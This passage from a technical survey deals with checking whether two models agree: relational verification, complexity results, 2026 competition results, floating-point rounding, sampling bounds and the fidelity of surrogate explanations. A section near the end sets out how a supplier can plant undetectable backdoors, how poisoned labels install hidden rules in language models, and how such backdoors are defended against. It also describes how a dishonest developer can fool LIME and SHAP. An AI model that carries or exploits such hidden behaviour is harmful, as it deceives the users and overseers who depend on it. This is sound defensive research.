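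Unlike VeryDiff, none of these approaches uses the fact that the two halves of a product network may be almost identical.

### Splitting on the difference between neurons

SABRE, the tool presented in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, splits the search on which of two matching neurons has the larger sum, rather than on whether one neuron's sum is positive or negative, as an ordinary search does. In a small example from the paper, splitting on a single neuron bounds the final difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the difference between two neurons raises the lower bound to −0.067. To choose where to split, SABRE estimates how much each possible split would tighten the final bound.

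The researchers tested it on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. They first ran RaVeN, an existing tool that bounds differences without splitting, and then tried to solve the problems it had left open:

| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting on single neurons (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
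| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

SABRE added 204 solved problems to RaVeN's 115. With random splits it added only 116, so the choice of split accounts for much of the gain. On the photographs, splitting on single neurons did better overall. It was ahead by 16 problems to 5 when the two inputs could differ by only one grey level, but behind by 4 to 8 when they could differ by three. The researchers suggest that splitting on differences gains little when the differences are small, particularly in a network with many unstable neurons.

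About 60% of the problems remained unsolved, and more time would not necessarily help, because SABRE is not a complete method. Knowing which of two neurons has the larger sum does not make either ReLU linear, so SABRE could determine the sign of every difference and still produce a loose bound.

SABRE's main target is also a different property, *global robustness*, which compares two runs of one network. A network is globally robust if, whenever two inputs from a large region differ by at most ε in each coordinate, its outputs for them differ by at most δ. The splitting rule should also work for comparing two models, since it needs only matching neurons and bounds on their differences, but the paper has no tests on pairs of different networks.

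### Why no method is fast on every pair

A single input can prove that two networks are not equivalent, and anyone can check it by running both networks. Finding such an input is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as many other search problems with no known fast general method. Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete. Teuber and colleagues cite an earlier proof of this for ε-equivalence of ReLU networks and add a proof for Top-1 equivalence.

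The argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a pair of networks. Each variable in the puzzle is true or false, and each clause lists three conditions, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The task is to choose values for the variables so that every clause has at least one true condition. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes ReLU building blocks for 3-SAT formulas, which keep the argument short.

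Write true as 1 and false as 0. The clause above becomes the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Let V(x) be the sum of these neurons over all m clauses. A network's inputs can also be fractions, so each variable needs a penalty, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and otherwise equals the distance to the nearer of them. Let T(x) be the sum of the penalties, and compare

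> f(x) = ReLU(1 − V(x) − m·T(x)) with f₀(x) = 0.

If some assignment satisfies every clause, V and T are both zero there and f outputs 1. If none does, rounding each variable of any input x to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that fails at least one clause, so V is at least 1 at the rounded input. Rounding changes V by at most m·T(x), so V(x) + m·T(x) is at least 1 and f(x) is 0. The maximum deviation M is therefore 1 if the puzzle has a solution and 0 if it has none. A fast method for deciding whether M is below 0.5, or for estimating M to within 0.4, would solve every such puzzle quickly.

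The construction also works for Top-1 equivalence. Let the reference give two classes the scores 0.5 and 0, and let the new model give them 0.5 and f(x). The two models choose different classes only where f exceeds 0.5, which again requires a solution to the puzzle. (Teuber and colleagues take a different route, through the verification of a single network with strict inequalities.)

Unless a fast method exists for all NP-complete problems, which most researchers doubt, every method will be slow on some pairs of networks, though the pairs that matter to an engineer may still be easy. Networks that encode logic puzzles can also be easy. The 2026 verification competition included 100 such networks, with 2 to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all of them, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Yet according to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000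 checks on six image classifiers within 1,000 seconds each, even though the developers had trained those classifiers to be provably robust. On the worst classifier, 14% of the checks were unfinished.

### What makes a search slow

The number of unstable neurons matters most, because each one may double the number of cases. It depends heavily on the region. SABRE's developers took 45 problems and varied how many of the inputs could change:

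| Share of inputs that can change | Unstable neurons (average, out of 2,068) | Solved by SABRE | Solved by splitting on single neurons (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 17 | 41 | 40 |
| One quarter | 36 | 40 | 28 |
| One half | 83 | 35 | 20 |
| All | 406 | 24 | 17 |

Seventeen unstable neurons allow about 131,000 combinations of signs, few enough to list. With 406 there are about 10¹²², so a search can finish only if its bounds rule out nearly all of them. Widening the range of each input also increases the number of combinations, because more neurons' sums can then change sign.

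Unstable neurons can slow a search even when the function stays the same. A program called ReluSplitter makes more of a network's neurons unstable without changing its outputs. On a competition benchmark of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems, but PyRAT, the third-placed tool, solved 94. The time needed to compare two models therefore depends on how each function is represented as a network, as well as on how much the models disagree.

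Bounds get looser with depth because errors accumulate from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this growth in a digit network by replacing some of the more careful bounds with plain ranges, which ignore the inputs that neurons share. With two layers, the final bounds did not change noticeably. With four layers they moved by about 4 to 6, and with six by more than 700.

Cutting the region into smaller boxes is practical only when there are few inputs, as already seen with VeryDiff. Halving every input's range once produces 32 boxes for five inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 784-pixel image of a digit.

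### Sizes that tools handled in 2026

The yearly competition had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 it had eleven teams and 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won that year, solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular problems on a single GPU with an average time limit of about 140 seconds per problem. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it gave no incorrect answers on the regular benchmarks. NeuralSAT came fourth, and Marabou did not take part.

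These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Region | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Image generator and checker | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges | 20 of 21 |
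| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to an image | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Up to one grey level per pixel | 123 of 200 |
| Large photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on a network with 138 million parameters but only 62% on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because the transformer benchmark leaves out cases that a simple method could prove. The 100-class benchmark does too, so both success rates understate what the tool can do on an ordinary image. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. The benchmarks in the table show that the tools can handle a large region with a handful of inputs or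 a tiny region with thousands, but none of them combines a large region with thousands of inputs.

A tool's claimed proofs also need some scrutiny. ACT, in tenth place, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to detect. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. NeuralSAT had 94 answers marked incorrect, a count that includes missing counterexamples. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

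Nearly all these problems concern one network, and a search over two networks of the same size has about twice as many neurons to split on. LinearizeNN, the benchmark that compares an aircraft controller with a linear model, has become easy, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. The controller has 203,000 parameters, but only four inputs vary. A new benchmark, "isomorphic_acasxu", appears from its name to compare equivalent collision-avoidance networks, but the organisers have not yet published a description. Only four tools scored on it. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32.

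Memory also limits the size of networks, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to ease this limit by splitting α,β-CROWN across two GPUs. In one version, each GPU holds half of every large matrix. For a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut the memory needed on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. However, this version uses plain ranges for some of the intermediate bounds, which caused the large errors in the six-layer network. The other version divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when it is needed. It cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on networks with layers of 4,096 neurons or more, and its bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU.

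Those savings disappeared once branch and bound began. In one test the weights took up 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes for thousands of simultaneous cases took about 1.5 gigabytes, and the two-GPU version does not divide the slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name this as the next problem to solve. Dividing the cases among GPUs could also save time, but the gain is small when the number of cases grows exponentially. If each additional unstable neuron doubles the work, eight GPUs can handle only three more unstable neurons than one GPU can in the same time.

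### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most verifiers model networks as if computers used exact real numbers, but programs usually store each number in 32 bits and round after every operation. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15, but about 0.93749994 for an x three millionths larger. So a proof that SoftSign never decreases, though correct for real numbers, does not hold for the program. Rounding also makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

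This matters less for witnesses than for certified upper bounds, because anyone can run a witness through the deployed program and check whether the outputs still differ. Manino and colleagues translated existing competition networks into C code and reran the known counterexamples. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of 208 properties. They had no comparable way to recheck the proofs, so they had to trust them.

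Near the threshold, two tools can give opposite answers without either being clearly wrong. The 2026 competition therefore gave full points for a counterexample that missed the required output by no more than 0.0001, but did not count it as evidence against another tool's proof. A certified upper bound well below the tolerance is safer because the margin can absorb rounding errors, provided someone has bounded them.

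The direct solution would be to verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct answer for each program and allowed 15 minutes of processor time. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them the code for the mathematical functions that the programs call, such as the exponential, made little difference. Some verifiers improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the test set.

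For a network with one input, a simpler exact method is to run it on every input in the range. Manino and colleagues trained 16 small networks to imitate a polynomial and ran each one on all of the roughly two billion 32-bit numbers between −2 and 3 to find where it differed most from the polynomial. The result includes every rounding error in the network. Two such inputs would have about 5 × 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take almost 150 years to test at a billion runs per second.

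## What sampling and black-box search can show

The methods described so far work from a model's leaves, curves or weights. Some users have no access to these, and some networks are too large for the methods to finish. Anyone who can run both models can still compare their outputs on chosen inputs, even if a supplier offers only an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs (*black-box* access). Comparing outputs takes little computation and works for every type of model, but people often draw stronger conclusions than the results support.

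### Three claims from one test

Suppose a tester draws 13,809 inputs at random from the region, runs both models on each, and finds a largest difference of 0.03. The tester might then make three claims:

1. *The maximum deviation is at least 0.03.* This is certain, because the tester has a witness.
2. *At most 0.1% of the region has a deviation above 0.03.* This is a statistical bound, and the tester can have 99.9999% confidence in it.
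3. *The maximum deviation is not much more than 0.03.* This does not follow from the test alone, however many inputs the tester draws.

### How many samples a statistical bound needs

Let t be a deviation and p a small share of the region. If more than p of the region has a deviation above t, a random input misses that part with probability below 1 − p, and N independent inputs all miss it with probability below (1 − p)^N. The tester chooses N so that (1 − p)^N is at most a small number β. If no sampled deviation exceeds t, then with confidence 1 − β, at most p of the region exceeds t. Taking logarithms gives the number of samples:

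> N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, this is 13.8155 / 0.0010005, which rounds up to 13,809. *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, by Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, works out explicit sample sizes of this kind for control systems with uncertain parameters.

The tester can set t to the largest deviation in the sample instead of choosing it in advance. Let t* be the deviation that is exceeded on exactly a fraction p of the region. The largest sampled deviation falls below t* only if every sample misses that part of the region, which again has probability (1 − p)^N. According to *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008), the formula is exact in this case, so a smaller sample cannot give the same guarantee.

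The formula does not contain the number of features or the size of the models. The tester needs 13,809 samples whether the inputs have two features or 784 pixels. Raising the confidence costs little, but shrinking the uncovered share is expensive:

| Share of the region that may exceed t | Samples for 99% confidence | Samples for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 13,809 |
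| 0.01% | 46,050 | 138,149 |
| One millionth | 4.6 million | 13.8 million |

A test can also allow a few samples above t. A formula in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) gives about 30,600 samples for p = 0.001 and the same confidence when up to five of them may exceed t. The test can also be used to choose among several models. Suppose an engineer prunes a network in 100 ways, tests every version on the same inputs, and keeps one that never deviates by more than t. Testing 100 versions makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Dividing β by 100 corrects for this and raises the required sample only to about 18,400. But an engineer who retrains the model to remove the deviations found must draw new inputs for the next test, because the model now depends on the old ones.

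Estimating the size of the bad share takes far more samples than showing that it is small. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, to show that about 1/ε² samples are enough for an error of ε. For an error of at most 0.001 at the same confidence as before, the inequality gives about 7.3 million samples.

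### Rare deviations and the choice of distribution

A statistical bound does not limit how large the deviations in the uncovered share can be, as the spike showed. *Probabilistic Model Validation for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2014) applies the same formula to the largest sampled gap between a model and the system it describes, and warns that in general this gap need not be close to the true worst case. The uncovered share can also contain many people. If a lender samples from its own applicants and receives two million applications a year, an uncovered share of 0.1% is 2,000 applicants.

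The share also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. Suppose the models take 20 features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and all real inputs lie between 0.25 and 0.75 on every feature. This central cube fills 0.5²⁰ of the region, or about one millionth. If two models disagree badly throughout the cube and agree everywhere else, 13,809 uniform samples have only a 1.3% chance of hitting it. The tester would correctly conclude that the models agree on at least 99.9% of the region, even though they disagree on every real input.

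If real inputs fall in each part of the region at most k times as often as test inputs do, then the disagreement exceeds t on at most a fraction k·p of real inputs. In this example k is at least a million, so the bound is useless. Drawing test inputs from past data keeps k close to 1 as long as future data look the same, but the bound then covers few inputs unlike the past data.

Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, studied two worst-case criteria for choosing a distribution when the real one is unknown, and these favour the uniform distribution. Recent software tests leave the choice of distribution to the user. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a way to check that an online tool used by AI agents still behaves like its reference version. The check sends a secret random selection of test queries from a fixed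 bank, and its guarantee does not cover how the queries in the bank were chosen. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) compares a neural network with a simple state machine extracted from it, and states that passing the test means agreement under the sampling distribution, not exact equivalence.

### What a Lipschitz constant adds

A limit on how steeply the difference between the two models can change lets the tester draw conclusions about inputs between the tested ones. Let the region be a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and let the distance between two inputs be the largest change in any feature. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the difference. If the two models have constants of 6 and 4, for example, L is at most 10.

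To find the maximum to within a tolerance η, divide the cube into small cubes with sides of 2η/L and run both models at the centre of each. Every input is then within η/L of a centre, so its deviation is at most η above the deviation there. The largest deviation at any centre, plus η, is a certified upper bound on the maximum. The number of inputs to run is about

> (L / (2η))^d.

With L = 10 and η = 0.5, this is 10 points along each side. Two features need 100 runs, and twenty need 10²⁰, which would take about 3,200 years at a billion runs per second.

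Choosing the inputs more cleverly cannot reduce the number of runs needed in the worst case. Suppose a search makes fewer runs and finds no difference in any of them. The cubes of side 2η/L centred on its inputs are too few to fill the region, so some point in the region is more than η/L from every tested input. A function equal to L times the distance to the nearest tested input is zero at every tested input but exceeds η at that point. The search cannot distinguish this function from one that is zero everywhere, even if it chooses each input based on earlier results.

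A Lipschitz constant can also turn a statistical bound into a bound on the maximum. Suppose at most p of the cube has a deviation above t. If the maximum M were greater than t + L·r, for some r up to 1, every input within r of the worst one would also have a deviation above t. These inputs fill at least r^d of the cube, the smallest case being a worst input in a corner. This is impossible if r^d exceeds p, so

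> M ≤ t + L · p^(1/d).

With L = 10 and 13,809 random samples, M is at most t + 0.32 for two features. For twenty features the bound is t + 7.1, which is nearly useless because a function with L = 10 can vary by at most 10 over the whole cube. The bound loosens as features are added, even though the sample size does not depend on their number. For two features, an even grid of about the same size would do better, giving a margin of 0.04 with certainty. Wang and Jungers prove probabilistic bounds on the optimal value itself for convex problems, but making some of these bounds explicit also requires continuity and regularity conditions.

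### Faster search when the pieces are known

Many readable models are made of a few smooth pieces, though they may jump at the borders between them. Wei and colleagues study how much this smoothness helps a search for the maximum deviation. They measure the search by its *simple regret*, which is how far the best deviation found after q queries falls short of the true maximum. Their algorithm, Hierarchical Optimistic Optimization, divides the region into ever smaller cells and keeps querying the cells where the deviation could still be highest.

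If both models are black boxes, the regret is at most a constant times

> (ln q / q)^(1/(v + 2)).

The number v, the *near-optimality dimension*, describes how many inputs come close to the maximum. It is defined by how many balls of radius ε fit into the set of inputs whose deviation is within a fixed multiple of ε of the maximum. If this count grows like (1/ε)^v as ε shrinks, the dimension is v. The count stays about the same for a single pointed peak, so v is 0, but it grows for a broad, rounded peak, so v is larger. The 2 in the exponent allows for models with random outputs, since the search has to average out the randomness.

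If both models are readable, the user can list the pieces of each and search every overlap separately. The regret is then at most a constant times

> (K / q)^(s/(d + 2s)).

Here K is the number of overlapping pieces, at most 64 for two models with eight pieces each, and d is the number of features. The smoothness within a piece is described by s, which means that the output changes by at most a constant times the distance between inputs to the power s. For Lipschitz functions, s is 1 and the exponent becomes 1/(d + 2). Doubling the number of pieces then doubles the number of queries for the same bound. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many queries with two features and about four million times as many with twenty.

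The second bound improves on the first when v is much larger than d/s, which Wei and colleagues consider likely for a jagged black box. If only one model is readable, the first bound applies, because the difference between the models can be as jagged as the black box. Both formulas describe how quickly a search improves, but they leave the constant unstated, so they cannot be used to calculate a certified upper bound.

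### Searching for witnesses

Searching for large deviations usually finds a better witness than random sampling does. If the user has the weights of both models, the standard method is *gradient ascent*. It starts at a random input, computes the direction in which the deviation rises fastest, takes a small step that way, and moves back to the nearest point of the region if the step leaves it. After many steps it records the deviation and starts again elsewhere. A user with black-box access can estimate the direction by changing one feature at a time, which takes 785 runs of each model per step for a 784-pixel image.

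The small networks from the branch-and-bound example show how this can fail. There, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x − 0.6) and f₀(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1, and the largest deviation is 0.5. The outcome depends on the starting point:

| Starting point | Share of starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.6 | 20% | Climbs to x = −1, where the deviation is 0.4 |
| −0.6 to 0 | 30% | Does not move, because the deviation is 0 all around |
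| 0 to 1 | 50% | Reaches the maximum of 0.5 |

If gradient ascent reaches the maximum from about half of the starting points in the region, ten random starts will all miss it only about once in a thousand attempts. In a large network, the starting points that lead to the maximum may form a tiny part of the region, and nobody knows how tiny. Gradient ascent does not work on decision trees, because the gradient is zero within each leaf.

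The sample-size formula also applies to searches from random starting points. If 13,809 such searches find no deviation above t, then with 99.9999% confidence at most 0.1% of starting points lead to one. This is stronger than the same result from plain sampling, because a search that keeps the best input it visits never ends with a smaller deviation than it started with. It still does not bound the maximum deviation.

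### Estimating the maximum from the largest samples

*Extreme value theory* is a way to guess at values beyond the largest in a sample. It shows that the maximum of many random values, suitably rescaled, can only follow one of three families of distributions. One of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end point. A statistician can fit it to sampled maxima and use its end point to estimate the true maximum.

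*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) used this idea in CLEVER, a score for how far an input can move before a classifier changes its decision. CLEVER draws batches of inputs near the original, measures how steeply the chosen class's lead over another class changes at each one, and keeps the largest value from each batch. The fitted end point then serves as the estimated Lipschitz constant for that neighbourhood (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). If the lead is 3 and the estimated constant is 10, the input can apparently move by 0.3 before the class changes. The same procedure could estimate the steepness of the difference between two models, or the maximum deviation itself.

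The CLEVER paper says that nobody knows how close a plain sampled maximum is to the true one. Fitting a distribution does not remove the problem, because the fit uses only the sampled values. For the spiked function, nearly every batch would be all zeros, so the estimated maximum would be zero too. The estimate fails in a similar way for a model that rounds its inputs. The model's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and so is the estimated Lipschitz constant. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports Ian Goodfellow's objection that CLEVER gives only a statistical approximation of the lower bound it is meant to give, so the result is not a proof. An extreme-value estimate can suggest where to search further, but it should not replace L in the grid calculation.

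### Layer-by-layer bounds on a share of the region

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, March 2026) derives a bound on the bad share from the weights of a network and its compressed version, without drawing samples. It certifies *ε-γ similarity*: the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the region's volume. Li, Song and Li call γ a confidence level, but it has a different meaning from the confidence 1 − β in a sampling test, which accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample.

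Like NeuroDiff, SimCert first bounds the difference between the networks with two linear functions of the input, one below it and one above. It then treats each feature as an independent random number within its range and assesses how often the linear functions stay between −ε and ε.

To answer this, it uses *Bernstein's inequality*. Let Z be a random quantity with variance σ² that never strays more than m from its average. The probability that Z exceeds its average by at least a is then at most

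> exp(−a² / (2σ² + 2ma/3)).

PROVEN, an earlier framework for single networks, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which accounts for the range of Z but not its variance. Compression usually changes the output by similar amounts across the region, so the variance is small and Bernstein's inequality tends to give a tighter bound.

In an example by Li and colleagues, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. They ask for what share of inputs the difference stays within ±0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only 13.9% and Bernstein's 23.6%, while an exact calculation from the same two functions guarantees 78%, because the upper function never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one is at least −0.5 whenever x is above about −0.56. The exact calculation is easy with one feature. The inequalities become useful when many features contribute to the sum and the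 exact calculation is harder.

The linear functions also limit the deviation on the rest of the region. In the example, the difference is always between −0.54 and 0.43, so no input has a deviation above 0.54.

Li and colleagues tested SimCert on 45 collision-avoidance networks and on larger networks that classify digits and small photographs. On the collision-avoidance networks, the tool computed lower and upper limits on the share of similar inputs. Bernstein's inequality generally gave closer limits than Hoeffding's, most consistently at the strictest tolerance, 0.01.

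For the digits, 15 pixels could vary, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers looked for the largest range around an image over which they could certify a given share of inputs. On a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, the average range for 99.99% of inputs was 0.032 with Bernstein's inequality and 0.021 with Hoeffding's. With four layers, the average ranges were 0.017 and 0.012.

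For the photographs, they pruned a network with five layers of 2,048 neurons and let 30 pixels vary. They compared the range certified for 99.99% of inputs with the range that NeuroDiff certified for every input:

| Share pruned | Tolerance ε | Every input (NeuroDiff) | 99.99%, Hoeffding | 99.99%, Bernstein | Gain of Bernstein over NeuroDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 | 9% |
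| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 | 17% |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 | 19% |

Giving up the guarantee on one input in 10,000 therefore widened the range by no more than a fifth. A user who accepts such an exception could instead run both networks on about 138,000 random inputs. If none deviates by more than ε, the user can make the same statement with 99.9999% confidence. This would often work on a wider range, because running the networks does not overstate their differences. SimCert's result, by contrast, is certain and includes a limit on the remaining inputs. However, SimCert covers only feed-forward networks so far, and it assumes that features are independent, which suits a box of pixel noise better than data such as age and work experience.

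### Differences that no efficient test finds

Random tests and searches can miss rare deviations that arise by accident, and a supplier can deliberately plant ones that are even harder to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that if one-way functions exist, a supplier can make a model differ from its original at inputs that no efficient procedure will find without a secret key. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

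This is consistent with the sampling formula, because the affected inputs make up a negligible share of those a tester would draw. It is also consistent with the existence of complete methods, because those can take impractically long. But it means that a clean test, however large, cannot reassure a user who distrusts the supplier. The supplier could instead prove that it carried out the agreed training correctly, although the user would also have to control or check the random numbers used in training. That approach works better when the supplier only provides computing power than when it also designs the model.

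Later work has looked for protection that does not require finding the hidden inputs in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defense that checks each input as it arrives. In this setting, an attacker receives a randomly chosen input and alters a function so that its output changes on that input and on at most a fraction ε of other inputs. The defender sees a function and one input, and must decide whether they are the altered function and its special input or the original function and an ordinary input.

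The defender can train a predictor on the function's outputs at a small random sample of inputs, then use it to predict the output at the given input. Because the altered inputs are rare, the sample will probably contain none, and the prediction will reflect the original function. The defender repeats this several times with new samples and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the actual output. With unlimited computing time, the check becomes reliable when ε is small compared with 1/V, where V is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions of the given type can sort into two classes in every possible way.

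With limited computing time, the check works for any type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn. For decision trees of moderate size and uniformly distributed inputs, the check takes no longer than running the tree once. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient check works for all functions that a moderately sized circuit can compute. Their positive results also require the special input to be random, because an attacker who could choose it could hide the change too easily.

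Another approach replaces the model's answer without deciding whether it is suspicious. *Randomized smoothing* averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues found that this removes hidden changes only if the user knows how far an attacker can move an input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that an attacker can also corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that the model answers wrongly on every noisy copy.

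Their own method queries the model far from the input. Suppose the correct outputs are close to a linear function. To get an answer at x, the method picks two random points on a line through x, runs the model at both, and extends the straight line through the two outputs to x. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region, so both outputs are probably good even if an attacker has corrupted everything near x. The method repeats this and takes the median. On the spiked function, whose reference is a straight line, it would almost certainly return the reference's value even at the tip of the spike.

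At every input, including one the attacker chooses, the answer is within δ of a fixed clean function with overwhelming probability. The number of queries does not grow with the number of features, and the method needs no training data. However, extending a line magnifies errors, so with n features the model must already be within δ/(20n) of a linear function on most inputs. For 20 features and δ = 0.1, that is 0.00025. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no features, including shallow decision trees. All of these methods assume something about the true labels that the user may not be able to check.

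*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) narrows down who can hide a difference in this way. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of some training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model a hidden rule, anyone else can learn the rule by running the same training on a similar set of labelled examples. A rule that is too hard for others to learn is therefore also too hard to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

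The result does not cover someone who changes the weights directly, as a dishonest supplier could. The defender also needs the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that set off the hidden behaviour. Kaneko expects those inputs to come from deliberate attacks by testers or from investigations after an incident. If they are rare enough, random sampling will not supply them.

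## Checking explanations that stand in for a model

When a model is too complex to read, people often explain it with a *surrogate*, a simpler model trained to imitate it. A hospital might fit an eight-leaf decision tree to the outputs of a neural network and show doctors the tree. The surrogate should match the complex model, so the complex model is now the reference and the surrogate is the model under test. *Fidelity* is how closely the two match.

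The best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, build a separate surrogate for each prediction. To explain the output for one input, LIME makes altered copies of that input (5,000 by default), runs the model f on them, and fits a linear surrogate g that uses few features. Copies x′ closer to the original get a larger weight π(x′), and the fit minimises

> the sum over all copies of π(x′) · (f(x′) − g(x′))²

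plus a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation. SHAP makes a similar fit with weights derived from game theory.

### What average fidelity leaves out

Researchers also usually judge a surrogate by an average. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures the root-mean-square error over 50,000 samples near the input, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate predicts.

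A surrogate can match a model well on average but poorly near the input it is meant to explain. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small network on two-dimensional data and fitted surrogates around 50 inputs where the network was nearly undecided. The mean squared difference in predicted probability was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the input. These correspond to typical gaps of 0.23 and 0.33. Only about 4% of the sampled points were that close to the input, so they had little effect on the average.

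Many altered copies also describe impossible cases. When Burger added random noise to records from the Adult Income dataset, about 73% of the copies broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that capital gains can't be negative. Most of these copies came from the records of people with no capital gains or losses. Noise makes each of these two values negative half the time, so three quarters of such a person's copies are impossible. Noise that preserved the correlations between features didn't lower the share of impossible copies.

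*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest developer can exploit the difference between real inputs and altered copies of them. The researchers combined a biased classifier, a harmless classifier and a detector that predicts whether an input is real. The combined model gives the biased answer on real inputs and the harmless answer on altered ones.

One test combined a biased classifier with a harmless one, using records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The biased classifier labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, while the harmless one used only a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set, even though the combined model made exactly the same decisions as the biased classifier on those real records. For one defendant, the coefficient for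 race went from −0.42 to 0, and the coefficient for the made-up feature went from 0 to 0.42. The method worked less well on SHAP, where a version of the model designed to mislead it put the made-up feature first for 84% of defendants and matched the biased classifier's decisions for 91%.

Comparing the surrogate with the model on real records would reveal the trick, because race and the made-up feature give different labels for about half the defendants. A fidelity score computed on altered copies would miss it, because the surrogate describes the model's behaviour on those copies well.

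A surrogate that closely matches the model on real data may still predict actual outcomes less accurately than the model does. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear surrogate that scored 0.92 for how closely it matched a network predicting medical insurance costs, but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did.

### The triangle inequality

If a surrogate's fidelity held at every input, it could help to bound the maximum deviation of the complex model from a trusted rule f₀. When g is a small tree or an additive model, we can often compute its maximum deviation from the rule exactly. At every input,

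> |f(x) − f₀(x)| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − f₀(x)|.

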